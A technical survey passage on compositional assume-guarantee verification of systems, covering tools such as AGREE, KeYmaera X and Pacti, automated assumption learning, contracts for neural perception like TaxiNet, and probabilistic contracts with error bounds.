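Monolithic verification gets difficult because the number of combined states can grow exponentially with the number of components. Ten components with 1,000 states each can have up to 10³⁰ combined states. *Breaking up is hard to do* (2008) gives this state explosion as the reason for analysing components one at a time, since each is smaller than the whole system. But the method adds work, because somebody has to choose the components and write their contracts. Tools often proved a system faster or with a much shorter proof when people supplied good contracts, but most of the advantage disappeared when a program had to find the assumptions itself.

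### Flight control and wheel brakes

The AGREE tool checks contracts attached to an architecture model, which describes components and their connections but leaves out the code. *Compositional Verification of Architectural Models* (Cofer, 2012) applies it to an aircraft in which left and right flight guidance systems both feed an autopilot. The autopilot must never cause a sharp change in pitch, even when one guidance system fails and the other takes over. The system contract assumes that the pitch reading on each side changes by less than 3 units per step and that the two readings differ by less than 2 units. It guarantees that the autopilot's pitch correction stays below 5 units and changes by less than 5 units per step.

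AGREE works out the order in which data flows through the components and derives the usual proof obligations, here one for each of the three components' assumptions and one for the system guarantee.

The proof also uses a ready-made design pattern for choosing a leader. The pattern guarantees that at least one guidance system is active, except during a single switchover step. Engineers verify such a pattern once and can then reuse its guarantee in other designs, as long as they check the pattern's assumptions each time.

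The model checker Kind tests the obligations by k-induction, which checks that a property holds for the first k steps and that whenever it holds for k steps in a row, it also holds for the next. If the signals form a loop, the user has to choose where to cut it, usually at a time delay. Cofer gives no running times, so the example does not show how much time AGREE saves. In 2015, Backes, Cofer and colleagues used AGREE to formalize and prove requirements for a larger design, the quad-redundant flight control system of a NASA aircraft model.

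OCRA does a similar job for contracts in temporal logic. It generates the formulas that must hold for the component contracts to refine the contract one level up, as in the proofs for the aircraft wheel brakes. According to *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, an extension of OCRA also searches for weaker component guarantees that would still be enough, which would let more replacements qualify.

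### Trains, robots and cars

KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems that combine programs with physical motion. Each component has a control program and differential equations that describe how it moves. Neighbouring components don't need these equations because they only observe the component at certain moments, so its contract only has to limit what can change between two observations.

*Tactical Contract Composition for Hybrid System Component Verification* (Müller, Mitsch and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a robot that must avoid a moving obstacle. The obstacle guarantees that it moves at most S·t in t seconds, where S is its maximum speed, and the robot's contract assumes the same limit. If the robot measures the obstacle's position with an error of up to Λ, two readings can differ by up to S·t + 2Λ, because each may be wrong by Λ in opposite directions. The connection between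 the obstacle and the robot then fails its check. The researchers had to weaken the robot's assumption, change its controller and prove its contract again.

Once the component proofs and connection checks are complete, KeYmaera X automatically builds the proof of the whole system from them. Müller and colleagues compared the total time with that of a monolithic proof on four examples:

| System | By components | Monolithic | Manual proof steps, by components / monolithic |
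|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled robot | 189 s | 1,934 s | None / none |
| Train with radioed speed limits | 914 s | 15,306 s | None / none |
| Robot avoiding a moving obstacle | 718 s | 902 s | 31 / 96 |
| Car following another car | 753 s | 568 s | 50 / 131 |

The train figure is the sum of the separate times in the paper, which prints a total of 873 s. The two fully automatic examples gained the most, because a monolithic proof has to work through many combinations of the components' choices. The car example took longer to prove by components, because its monolithic model was already small and used tricks to reduce the number of variables, while the component version needed extra variables to keep track of time. The component proof still needed fewer than half as many manual steps.

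These systems are small, and one person wrote all the proof scripts in a similar style. The times also leave out the work of dividing each system into components. Müller and colleagues consider it an open question whether people find it easier to start with a component-based design or a monolithic one.

A monolithic proof that lets five controllers run in any order has to treat each of the 120 possible orders as a separate case. Earlier case studies usually verified only one order. *A Component-based Approach to Hybrid Systems Safety Verification* (Müller, Mitsch and colleagues, 2016) proves a composition theorem that covers every order at once.

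### Computing a contract for the connected system

AGREE and OCRA check contracts that an engineer supplies for both the components and the system. *Pacti* instead computes the contract of the connected system. As it does for missing components, it removes signals that don't belong in the result, because the contract would otherwise soon become too long to read or process.

The paper illustrates this with two buffers in series. The first assumes that its input i is at most 2 and guarantees an output o of at most i. The second assumes that o is at most 1 and guarantees an output o′ of at most o. To remove o from the assumptions, *Pacti* looks for a condition on i that ensures o ≤ 1. Since o ≤ i, the condition i ≤ 1 is enough. To remove o from the guarantees, it combines o′ ≤ o with o ≤ i and gets o′ ≤ i. The system contract is therefore "if i ≤ 1, then o′ ≤ i".

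In these two removals, *Pacti* may make an assumption stricter or a guarantee weaker, but never the reverse, so the resulting contract remains true, though it may be less informative than the exact one. For linear inequalities, it can use linear programming to check whether one contract refines another. However, it does not compose two components that feed each other if their assumptions concern the signals they exchange, so the circular proofs discussed earlier are largely outside its scope.

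The GR(1) extension of *Pacti* can compose contracts as well as compute missing ones. In its emergency-braking example, it composes the contracts of the supervisor, the vehicle and a component that predicts the distance to the obstacle. The resulting contract no longer includes the speed command, the driving mode or the speed.

Computation time depends heavily on the type and number of signals to remove. On one family of test problems with yes/no signals, removing two took 0.06 s and removing six took 27 s. With eight, the computation exceeded 600 s. With real-valued signals and linear constraints, removing up to eight took less than 0.8 s. An exact method based on automata was faster when there were many signals to remove or few requirements that something keep happening, and slower otherwise. Keeping the number of yes/no signals between components small should therefore help keep composition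 fast.

### How a program learns an assumption

All these tools need contracts to start from. Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani expected assume-guarantee reasoning to help with large verification problems, but found in *You assume, we guarantee* (1998) that its success depended critically on constructing suitable abstract descriptions of the components. Researchers then tried to automate this construction with L*, a learning algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987.

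Suppose two robots share a narrow aisle, and the system property is that they are never in it together. A lock regulates access, and the first robot enters only when it holds the lock. We want to find an assumption about the second robot that satisfies two conditions:

- With any second robot that meets the assumption, the first robot and the lock keep the aisle safe.
- The actual second robot meets the assumption.

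The second robot has three actions: acquire the lock, cross the aisle and release the lock. L* represents the assumption as a finite automaton, a diagram of states and transitions that specifies which sequences of actions are allowed. It builds a candidate automaton by using a model checker to test individual sequences. "Cross" alone is unsafe because the first robot might already be in the aisle, but "acquire" alone and "release" alone are safe. Based on these results, the first candidate never allows the second robot to cross.

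This assumption keeps the aisle safe, so it meets the first condition. It fails the second, because the actual robot can acquire the lock and then cross. The model checker returns this sequence as a counterexample and confirms that the sequence is safe, so the assumption was too strict. L* adds a state to record whether the robot holds the lock, and produces a new assumption that the robot crosses only while holding it. This assumption meets both conditions and completes the proof.

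A counterexample can also show that an assumption is too weak because it allows a sequence that leads to a collision. L* then excludes that sequence. If the actual second robot can produce it, the system itself is unsafe. *Learning to divide and conquer* (Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, 2008) describes a fully automatic framework built on this procedure. Counterexamples refine its initially approximate assumptions.

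The procedure is simple with three actions and one lock, but larger systems can require much more computation. If the weakest suitable assumption needs n states and the components can exchange k different actions, L* may generate up to n − 1 wrong assumptions. It also needs on the order of kn² checks of individual sequences, each run by the model checker. Ten yes/no signals that can change together give k = 1,024, so with n = 100 there are about 10 million checks. L* may find a sufficient assumption long before it reaches this limit. But in the worst case, n grows exponentially with the size of the component that needs the assumption, so state explosion recurs in the contract itself.

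### The strongest evidence against automation

For a long time, few people tested whether assume-guarantee reasoning was worth the effort. The thesis *Automating and evaluating assume-guarantee reasoning* explains that people had to develop assumptions by hand, which was difficult and limited the number of experiments. Learning the assumptions automatically made a systematic comparison possible.

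Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke published the first results of such a comparison in 2006, two years before the journal paper on the evaluation. For each system and property, they tried every way of dividing the system into two parts. This kept the results from depending on an unlucky choice of division, but it took many trials, because ten tasks can be divided into two groups in 511 ways. They used two verifiers, FLAVERS and LTSA, and made the systems larger by adding copies of repeated tasks. They compared the largest system that each approach could verify.

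Assume-guarantee reasoning could verify larger systems than monolithic verification in only a few cases, and those systems were only a few sizes larger. Cobleigh and colleagues called the result discouraging, though preliminary, and said it raised doubts about the method's usefulness.

This is serious evidence against the claim that dividing a system automatically reduces the work of verifying it. The researchers tried every division, where an engineer would normally try one, and still found little benefit. The result is weaker evidence about contracts that people write from their knowledge of a design, which can be much simpler than those a learning algorithm finds. The comparison also concerned verification from scratch. A method that takes no less work the first time can still save work later, if a team replaces one component ten times and has to repeat only a small part of the proof.

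### Smaller invariants and specifications written by agents

Recent work supports this more favourable view of contracts written by people. In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Dardik and Kang (2025) look for inductive invariants, which are formulas that are true at the start, stay true after every possible step and imply the safety property. These formulas become complicated because every step of the whole system has to preserve them, so Dardik and Kang give each component a contract and look for a separate invariant that only that component's steps have to preserve. Together, these local invariants form an invariant for the whole system.

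The first test of the method was on two-phase commit, a protocol by which several databases agree to complete or cancel a transaction. Endive, an existing program, took 34.8 s to find an invariant for the whole protocol, and 15.4 s, 30.4 s and 6.1 s for the three components. The components took 52 s in total, so the method saves time only if the three searches run in parallel, and then only about 4 s.

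The second case was a protocol that MongoDB, a database company, uses to keep copies of data consistent across servers. Endive could not find an invariant for the whole protocol, so the researchers constructed one by hand and proved it in 1,686 steps. When they split the protocol into three components, the proofs took 61, 123 and 188 steps, 372 in total. Endive found one of the three local invariants by itself in about 20 s, but the researchers still did most of the difficult work. They wrote the other two invariants, chose the components and wrote all the contracts.

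Language models may take over some of the work. HAMR, a tool for developing embedded systems from architecture models, lets engineers write contracts in the GUMBO language. HAMR translates system properties into proof obligations for Verus, a verifier for Rust code. Verus also checks each component's code against its contract.

One of its examples passes a pair of numbers, each between −100 and 100, through seven small components. One component adds 1 to the first number. Its contract accepts any input from −1,000 to 1,000, which rules out overflow and lets other systems use the component. The range of −100 to 100 is specific to this system, so the system proof has to carry it from one component to the next. Engineers currently have to write some of the intermediate statements by hand.

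HAMR's developers report that Claude Code and Codex, two programming agents based on language models, could write and verify system specifications with a high degree of automation in initial experiments. They give no success rates and call the tool a "usable prototype". Verus rejects a system property that does not follow from the contracts. It cannot check whether the agent chose the right property, so a specification that omits wet roads can still pass every check.

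### Has anyone replaced a component and kept the proof?

In their 2016 paper, Müller and colleagues illustrate such a replacement with a hypothetical change to a car's cruise control. One component chooses a target speed and another makes the car follow it. If a new controller took the target speed from the driver, the team would have to check only its contract and the connections. The paper does not report the time for an actual replacement.

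Whether reusing proofs saves time depends on the system, judging by a rough estimate from the 2018 times. The estimate assumes that a new component takes as long to verify as the old one. Replacing the train's radio control centre would take 306 s (127 s for the new component's proof and 179 s for the connection checks and the composition), compared with 15,306 s for a new monolithic proof. Replacing the following car in the cruise control example would take 618 s, more than the 568 s for the monolithic proof.

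In the MongoDB protocol, the component that manages elections guarantees that each term of office has at most one leader, and the component that manages the log relies on this. Dardik and Kang suggest that developers could replace the election scheme with a different one as long as it keeps that guarantee, but they did not try this.

The largest practical test of related methods was HACMS, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA began in 2012. Its teams replaced much of the software on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's unmanned Little Bird helicopter with verified components, and used AGREE to analyse the architecture. Security testers who controlled a non-critical part of the helicopter's software could not disrupt its flight. HACMS showed that engineers could put verified components into existing aircraft, but the original software had no system proof for them to reuse. The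 programme therefore supports building systems this way, but gives only indirect evidence of how much work later replacements would take.

Certification rules do give credit for reuse, though in a different form. DO-297, the 2005 guidance for modular avionics, allows an authority to accept a hardware module or an application separately from the aircraft. A later project can rely on that acceptance if it uses the module within its documented conditions, which work much like the assumption of a contract. DO-297 also has separate tasks for changing a module and for reusing one. After a change, the developer has to analyse which other parts the change affects and repeat the relevant verification.

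This credit covers only the evidence about the module, so the developer still has to show that the modules work together once installed in the aircraft. DO-333, a 2011 supplement on formal methods, allows developers to use proofs as part of the evidence for airborne software. A contract proof could therefore support the analysis of a change, but the developer would have to convince the authority that the contracts describe the real components and that the proof covers every way those components can affect each other.

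## How can a neural network be given a contract?

In the systems of the previous section, engineers could write each component's guarantee as a formula over its inputs and outputs. Nobody can do this for a network that finds pedestrians in camera images because, as with the traffic-light network described earlier, there is no formal definition of the correct answer for every possible picture. Using a second network to label the images would leave the same problem, since somebody would have to specify that network too.

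The usual solution is to treat the camera and the network as one component. Its input is the state of the world, such as the true distance to an obstacle, and its output is the network's estimate. A contract can then limit the difference between the two, as the braking car's camera contract does with its 2 m margin. This contract is easy to write but hard to check, because the component now includes everything that affects the picture, such as low sun, a dirty lens or worn paint.

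Tests can measure the network's accuracy only on a particular collection of images. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided the test images for one aircraft network by lighting. The network classified the aircraft's heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones. A single accuracy figure for this network therefore depends mostly on what share of the test images are dark.

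### Improvements that make the system worse

Contracts are also harder to write when one learned component receives another's output. Developers train the downstream component on the upstream network's actual output, so it comes to depend on that network's typical errors, which nobody has written down as an assumption. In 2015, Sculley and colleagues summed up this kind of dependence as "changing anything changes everything" and called it entanglement.

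Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fixes That Fail* that improving one network can make the whole system worse, even after developers retrain everything downstream. They studied a system that detects cars and pedestrians with two side-by-side cameras. One network estimates disparity, how far each point shifts between the left and right images. Nearby points shift more, so the system can convert disparities into distances and build a three-dimensional picture of the scene. Two more networks search this picture for cars and pedestrians.

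The researchers replaced the disparity network with one trained on a different objective, which reduced the average test error from 1.28 to 1.21. They then retrained the detectors. The car detector's average precision, a score out of 100 that is higher when the detector finds more cars with fewer false alarms, fell from 39.91 to 38.75. A second type of car detector also got slightly worse. The new disparity network had a smaller error within 20 m (1.21 instead of 1.32) but a larger one beyond that (1.20 instead of about 1.1), and most of the cars were far away.

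The test counted only pedestrians within 20 m, where the new disparity network was better, so distance does not explain why one pedestrian detector's score fell from 34.42 to 27.64. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to the detector's training, which included distant pedestrians whose outlines had become noisier. When they trained the detector only on nearby pedestrians, the new disparity network raised its score from 30.53 to 34.20.

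A contract that limited the error separately at each distance could have revealed that the new disparity network was not a refinement of the old one, but only if someone had known that distance mattered. Wu and colleagues also describe hypothetical cases where the problem would be harder to see, such as two upstream networks whose errors cancel out. Correcting one of them removes the cancellation, so the system could perform worse. Limits on each network's error would not reveal this, because the new network meets every limit that the old one met. A proof based on those limits would remain valid because it never relied on the cancellation.

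Small changes can also add up within one component. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a detector of faked medical images that revises itself in rounds. In one run, it adopted seven changes at once, each of which had passed as safe on its own. It then recognized 94% of real images but only 72% of fakes, though it had previously been better at recognizing fakes, and ten more rounds did not repair the damage. The example shows why approving changes one at a time may not be enough, although it did not test replacing an upstream network.

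### TaxiNet

Researchers have tried several ways of specifying a network on TaxiNet, part of an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet takes a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels and estimates the cross-track error (the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft and the line in degrees). A conventional controller uses these two estimates to steer. The aircraft moves, the camera takes another picture, and the cycle repeats.

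The system is safe as long as the aircraft stays within 8 m of the line and within 35° of its direction. Corina Păsăreanu's slides, *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, report that TaxiNet's average errors on 11,108 images were 1.185 m and 7.86°. These averages are small compared with the limits, but they don't show how large the worst errors are or where they occur.

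### Deriving the requirement from the rest of the aircraft

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) leave the network out of the analysis and derive the weakest assumption about it under which the controller and the aircraft stay safe. This is the same idea as the quotient, with the camera and network as the missing component.

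In the simplest version of their model, the aircraft is left of the centre line, near it or right of it, and it is heading left, straight or right. "Near" means within 2.7 m, and "straight" means within about 11.67°. The controller chooses its command from the estimated position and heading:

| Estimated position | Heading left | Heading straight | Heading right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left of the line | Turn right | Turn right | Go straight |
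| Near the line | Turn right | Go straight | Turn left |
| Right of the line | Go straight | Turn left | Turn left |

Suppose the aircraft is actually right of the line and heading right. If it goes straight, it leaves the taxiway, and if it turns further right, it exceeds the heading limit. Only a left turn is safe, so the network has to return one of the three estimates that lead to a left turn. For example, if the aircraft is 4 m right of the line and pointing 20° right, the network is allowed to report 0 m and 20°, even though the position is wrong. It must not report 0 m and 0°, because the controller would then go straight.

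When the aircraft is near the line and heading straight, any single estimate is safe, because the controller can still correct the resulting movement at the next step. The requirement is therefore much weaker than "estimate the position and heading correctly".

The algorithm finds these requirements for all situations as follows:

1. Check that the aircraft is safe with perfect estimates. This exposes mistakes in the controller before the network comes into question.
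2. Let the network return any estimate in any situation, and find every run that ends in a violation.
3. Work backwards from the violations and mark the situations in which the network can no longer prevent one.
4. Forbid every estimate that leads to a violation or to a marked situation. The sequences that remain form the weakest assumption.

Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that a camera and network keep the modelled aircraft safe if and only if they satisfy this assumption. They also extract a separate rule for each true state, like the one for the aircraft on the right. A camera and network that satisfy all these rules also satisfy the assumption, and a team can test the rules on single labelled images instead of sequences. Boeing, the study's industrial partner, used the rules to help work out requirements for the network.

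The assumption refers to the aircraft's true position, which the aircraft does not know while moving. The researchers therefore compute a second assumption that uses only the estimates. This second assumption can be stricter, because it must reject a sequence of estimates if any run with those estimates would be unsafe. In the simplest model, which divides the position into three intervals, it has 7 states, compared with 99 for the controller and aircraft together. With 101 intervals, it has 301 states, compared with 92,709, and takes about 82 seconds to compute.

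A program could check the network's estimates against this second assumption and stop the aircraft before an unsafe estimate takes effect. This works in the model because each command moves the aircraft in exactly one way, so the program can calculate the true position from the starting point and the commands. On a real taxiway, wind or a slippery surface could change where the aircraft ends up. The model would have to include such movements, which would probably make the assumption stricter.

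The proof holds for the controller and aircraft combined with any network that meets the assumption, but it doesn't show that TaxiNet does. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to check this formally because the network is large and the camera and surroundings are hard to model. They can only estimate how often TaxiNet violates the assumption, using error rates measured on the Boeing images.

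Those rates suggest that TaxiNet often violates the assumption. When the aircraft is near the line and heading straight, the network wrongly estimates a left heading 30.4% of the time. Largely because of this error, the controller turns right in 29.4% of cases, which puts the aircraft right of the line and heading right. In that state, about 25.7% of the estimates are unsafe. Including the much rarer failures after a wrong left turn, the assumption fails within the first two estimates in about 7.7% of runs. This calculation treats the errors in position and heading as independent, as the model does. Over longer runs, the probability of a violation approaches 1, though more slowly with a more accurate version of the network.

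The assumption is derived without using the network, so it stays the same when the team replaces the network. The team only has to test the new network against the same rules, and can keep the same monitoring program. If the team replaces the controller instead, it has to compute the assumption again.

### Fitting an error bound to data

The assumption for TaxiNet comes from what the aircraft needs. A perception contract usually starts from what the network can do. Astorga, Hsieh, Madhusudan and Mitra developed the approach in a 2023 paper on the safety of systems with learned perception. For each true state x, the contract gives a set M(x) of estimates that the network may return. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines it for a given range of environments and an invariant set, which is a set of states that the system never leaves once it is inside. The contract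 has to meet two conditions:

- For every state in the invariant set and every environment in the range, the network's estimate lies in M(x).
- If the controller receives only estimates from M(x), the system stays in the invariant set.

Because M(x) depends on the state, the contract can be strict where accuracy matters and loose elsewhere. Suppose the braking car's camera can be wrong by up to 6% of the true distance. The old flat limit of 2 m would exclude this camera, because its error can reach 3.6 m at 60 m, but the proof still works with it. The last reading above 30 m means a true distance of more than 30/1.06 = 28.3 m, so after another 2 m of travel and 25 m of braking, the car stops at least 1.3 m from the obstacle. The condition on the first reading also holds, because at more than 32 m the camera reports more than 30 m.

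Engineers fit such a contract by recording the network's estimates in many known states and choosing sets M(x) that cover them. They then use a proof tool to try to establish the condition on the controller. Researchers have done this for vision-based lane keeping and automated landing, and have used the contracts to prove, for example, that a car stays within its lane.

The rules for TaxiNet also assign a set of permitted estimates to each true state, so the two methods can be combined by comparing their sets. If, in every state, the set that covers the network's recorded errors lies inside the set that the aircraft tolerates, the aircraft is safe as long as the network makes no errors worse than those recorded. TaxiNet would fail this test because, according to the measured rates, about a quarter of its estimates are unsafe when the aircraft is right of the line and heading right. Any set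 that covered those estimates would include some that lead the aircraft off the taxiway.

The team then has to improve the network, change the controller or restrict the environments in which the contract applies. In *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), Li, Yang and colleagues describe an algorithm that refines a contract using both the data and the system requirement. They applied it to an aircraft landing on a runway and a drone flying through a series of gates. The resulting contracts state the conditions under which each vehicle can complete its task safely. The analysis also found conditions that might make the task unsafe, such as a sun low over the horizon. Excluding low sun can restore the proof, but it adds an assumption to the system contract.

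A controller can also use a perception contract while the system is running. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* finds all the states that could have produced an estimate, then uses a measure of risk to correct the estimate. If the error is at most 2 m, for example, a reading of 30 m means the obstacle is between 28 m and 32 m away, and a cautious correction would give the controller 28 m. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) trains a model to predict this uncertainty directly from the estimate, so that downstream components can allow for it. Because the model is learned, its predictions also need evidence that they are correct.

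Engineers can prove that the system stays safe if every estimate lies within the set that the perception contract gives for it. They establish by measurement that the estimates do so, and the measurement covers only the states and environments in the data. The team therefore has to test a new network against the old sets, and has to repeat the proof for the controller only if some estimates fall outside them.

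Neither of these methods gives much information about a network that sometimes breaks its contract. Watson and colleagues object that contracts in general ensure safety when components meet them but give no indication of how safe the system is otherwise. This is a serious limitation for a network like TaxiNet, whose errors are frequent but often harmless.

### From error limits to error rates

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) replaces TaxiNet and its camera with a table of error rates. The table comes from a confusion matrix, which counts how often images of each true state lead to each estimate. If C(s, y) is the number of images of state s for which the network returned y, the estimated probability of y in state s is

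α(s)(y) = C(s, y) / (sum of C(s, y′) over all estimates y′)

The controller turns each estimate into a command, which moves the aircraft to a new state. The probability of moving from s to s′ in one step is the sum of the probabilities of all the estimates that lead to that move. The whole system becomes a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. A probabilistic model checker can then compute the chance that the aircraft leaves the taxiway within a given number of steps. The size of the network does not affect this computation, because the table has only one row for each state.

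The study also tested a run-time guard, which rejects images that the network is likely to misread. The guard uses rules extracted from the network's internal activity, such as "if this neuron is off and that one is on, the estimate is probably wrong". Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1%) passed, and the study used these to build a second table of error rates. If several images fail, the system aborts and can hand control to the pilot.

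Curves of the resulting safety probabilities show a benefit from the guard. Calculated from the model's error rates, the probability of exceeding the heading limit within two steps is about 1.0% without the guard and 0.4% with it. The guard achieves this partly by rejecting almost one image in five, so a fair comparison should also count how often the pilot has to take over.

The model checker's answer is exact for the Markov chain, but the rates in the chain are measurements. The researchers therefore computed confidence intervals for the rates and the safety probabilities. These intervals account for the limited number of images, but not for images that misrepresent the real taxiway. Păsăreanu answers this objection by calling the method an average-case analysis and arguing that a system should be safe at least in the average case. That is a reasonable minimum, but a much weaker guarantee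 than the weakest assumption provides.

The chain also treats the errors at successive steps as independent once the true state is known. If a skid mark causes the network to make an error on one image, it may well cause the same error on the next, because the two images show almost the same piece of taxiway. A run of identical errors is then more likely than the chain predicts, and such a run could take the aircraft off the taxiway.

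### One lighting condition at a time

Putting all the images in one table hides the effect of any lasting condition, so Watson and colleagues made separate tables for bright and dark images. The tables differ in the type of mistake as well as the number. For an aircraft near the line and heading straight, TaxiNet gave the right answer for 964 bright images and reported a left heading for 44. For dark images, it gave the right answer for 499 and reported a left heading for 621.

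They call 20 steps in one condition a scenario and summarize it in two parts. The vector b gives the probability of an error during the scenario for each starting state. The matrix A gives the probability of reaching each safe state at the end without an error on the way. If one scenario follows another, the combined summary is

A = A₁A₂ and b = b₁ + A₁b₂

The term b₁ covers errors in the first scenario, and A₁b₂ covers errors in the second after a safe passage through the first. Once the summaries exist, combining them takes very little computation, however many scenarios are in the sequence.

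The researchers calculated the worst-case probability of an error for an aircraft that starts near the line and heading straight with a probability of at least 90%:

| Lighting over 40 steps | Probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Mixed at random at every step | 30.7% |

The last row shows the result of using one table for all the images. Its figure of 30.7% is about ten times too high for an aircraft that taxis only in bright light and far too low for one that taxis only in the dark. An operator who saw only this figure might reject the system, even though restricting it to bright conditions would remove most of the risk.

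Often nobody knows in advance how the light will change. For such cases, the researchers look for a condition φ on the probabilities of the aircraft's starting states. Suppose that from any start that meets φ, every scenario has an error probability of at most ε, and that φ holds again after every scenario without an error. Then the probability of an error in k scenarios, in any order, is at most

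1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

For bright scenarios alone, a suitable φ exists with ε = 0.01. The bound is 9.6% after ten scenarios and 63% after a hundred. For bright and dark scenarios in any order, ε is 0.306, and the bound reaches 84% after five. The rule is sound but may overstate the risk, because it assumes the worst permitted start for every scenario.

The method can also be used to find where a system may operate. In a simulated racing car with a laser scanner, the scenarios were track segments that turned left, turned right or went straight. From a good starting position, the worst-case error probability was 6.9% for four right turns in a row and 33.8% for four left turns in a row. With perfect estimates, the controller could handle any track, so the difference came from the network. The researchers conclude that the car might be acceptable on clockwise tracks but not on anticlockwise ones.

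The proof here establishes how error rates in separate scenarios combine, provided that the list of conditions is complete and the rates are right. Fog or a wet surface would need its own images and summary. Watson and colleagues advise treating the absolute figures with caution because their models greatly simplify the real systems. They also assume that the lighting and the aircraft's position on a coarse grid fully determine the error rates, and they leave gradual changes in light to future work.

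If the team replaces the network, it has to run the new one on the images for every condition and rebuild the tables and summaries. This is quick if the images are already available, as computing the TaxiNet summaries took about 80 seconds on a laptop. The models of the controller and the aircraft stay the same. But the old safety probability does not apply to the new network, even if that network is more accurate in every condition, because a different mixture of errors can lead the aircraft along a different path. Combining probabilities across several uncertain components raises further problems.

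### Finding the component that failed

Even if nobody can prove that a network meets its contract, the contract can help investigators after a failure. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) uses an example inspired by Alice, Caltech's driverless car in a 2007 DARPA competition. Alice's perception component reports which of three places at an intersection other cars occupy. A planner decides what Alice should do, and a tracker carries out the plan. The perception component's contract assumes that visibility is not poor, and guarantees that the component reports a car in a place exactly when one is there.

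Suppose Alice enters the intersection although another car is already there. If visibility was good and perception did not report the car, perception broke its contract. If perception reported it, investigators can examine the planner and the tracker. If visibility was poor, perception may have missed the car without breaking its contract, and investigators should ask why Alice was driving in those conditions.

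This works without defining a car in pixels, because people can establish afterwards where the cars were, from other recordings or the images themselves. They also have to decide what counts as poor visibility, and that decision can shift the blame from the network to whoever let Alice drive. Diagnosis is harder when a learned component depends on something that no contract mentions. For example, after the disparity network was replaced, investigators who checked only the new network's average error would have cleared it and blamed the car detector.

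## What can be promised when contracts hold only with some probability?

A network like TaxiNet breaks any useful contract on some runs, but a team can still try to show that it rarely does. The camera's contract can stay the same, while the claim about the camera changes from "every trace satisfies the contract" to "a randomly drawn trace satisfies the contract with probability at least 0.99". A probabilistic contract combines a contract with a required probability.

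The team also has to specify the operating distribution, from which the random traces are drawn. This is the probability distribution of situations for which the team claims the guarantee, such as a certain mix of weather, traffic and starting speeds. The same camera might satisfy its contract on 99% of drives in a dry city and on 90% in a snowy one.

A trace on which the assumption fails still counts as satisfying the contract, which can make a component look better than it is. Suppose the camera's contract assumes daylight, only 10% of drives are in daylight, and the camera makes too large an error on half of those. It breaks its contract on 5% of all drives, so it satisfies the contract with probability 0.95. A reader would also want to know its failure rate in daylight, which is 50%.

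### Estimating the probability from tests

Suppose a team reports with 95% confidence that its car is safe on at least 99% of runs. The 99% is a lower bound on the probability that a run is safe. The 95% confidence means that if many teams tested the same car and used the same method, at least 95% of them would get a bound no higher than the true probability. More testing can raise either number without making the car safer.

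The simplest case is a series of N independent test runs without a failure. If the car fails with probability q, the chance of such a series is (1 − q)^N. Let β be the risk of error that the team accepts, for example 0.05. If q is so high that (1 − q)^N is below β, a series without failures would be a surprise, so the team rules out those values. The remaining values satisfy

q ≤ 1 − β^(1/N)

For 30 runs and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.095, the 9.5% mentioned earlier for the warehouse robot's 30 safe episodes. At this confidence level, the bound is close to 3/N for large N, so a team needs about three million runs without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one in a million. If some runs fail, the Clopper–Pearson interval extends the same reasoning.

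### Adding up failure probabilities

Let the camera satisfy its contract with a probability of at least p₁, and the controller with at least p₂. They fail with probabilities of at most 1 − p₁ and 1 − p₂. The probability that at least one of them fails cannot exceed the sum of these two numbers, because the sum counts the runs on which both fail twice. Therefore

P(both satisfy their contracts) ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁) − (1 − p₂) = p₁ + p₂ − 1

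By the union bound, the component contracts all hold with probability at least 1 minus the sum of their failure probabilities. If the contracts and the wiring imply the system contract, the system satisfies it with at least that probability.

The union bound covers the worst case, in which no two components ever fail on the same run. Here is how it compares with other patterns of failure if each component satisfies its contract with a probability of 0.99:

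| Pattern of failures | 10 components | 100 components |
|---|---|---|
| Never on the same run (union bound) | 0.90 | 0 |
| Independent of each other | 0.904 | 0.366 |
| Always on the same runs | 0.99 | 0.99 |

With ten components, assuming that they fail independently barely improves the guarantee. With a hundred, the union bound gives no guarantee, and each component would have to meet its contract with probability 0.9999 for the system to reach 0.99.

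Independence is hard to justify because components can share causes of failure. Heavy rain, for example, can both blur the camera's view and make the road slippery. Shared causes do little harm if a system needs all its components, since they concentrate the failures on fewer runs. But they are dangerous for backups. Two computers that each fail on 1% of runs both fail on 0.01% if their failures are independent, but on 1% if they always fail together, as the two units on Ariane 501 did. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) explicitly requires conditional independence for multiplying reliabilities along a chain of software agents.

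### Combining tests, proofs and assumptions

Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, a paper they revised in 2026, present a tool that calculates such bounds for a whole system. It accepts three kinds of evidence that a component satisfies a contract:

- **Tests:** The tool draws random situations from a description in Scenic, a programming language for such scenes. It simulates the system in them, counts the traces that satisfy the contract and calculates a lower bound on the probability.
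- **Proofs:** The user supplies a proof in Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs. If Lean accepts it, the contract holds with probability 1.
- **Assumptions:** The user states a probability and a confidence level, and justifies them outside the tool, for example with a manufacturer's specification.

A bound for one contract also applies to any contract that it refines. For composition, conjunction and merging, the tool uses the union bound and multiplies the confidence levels. Multiplying assumes that the evidence for each contract is independent, which may be false if the same simulations test several contracts. Applying a union bound to the confidence levels as well would remove this assumption and barely lower the combined confidence. Two bounds with 99.9% confidence each are both correct with a probability of at least 99.8%, compared with 99.8001% from multiplying.

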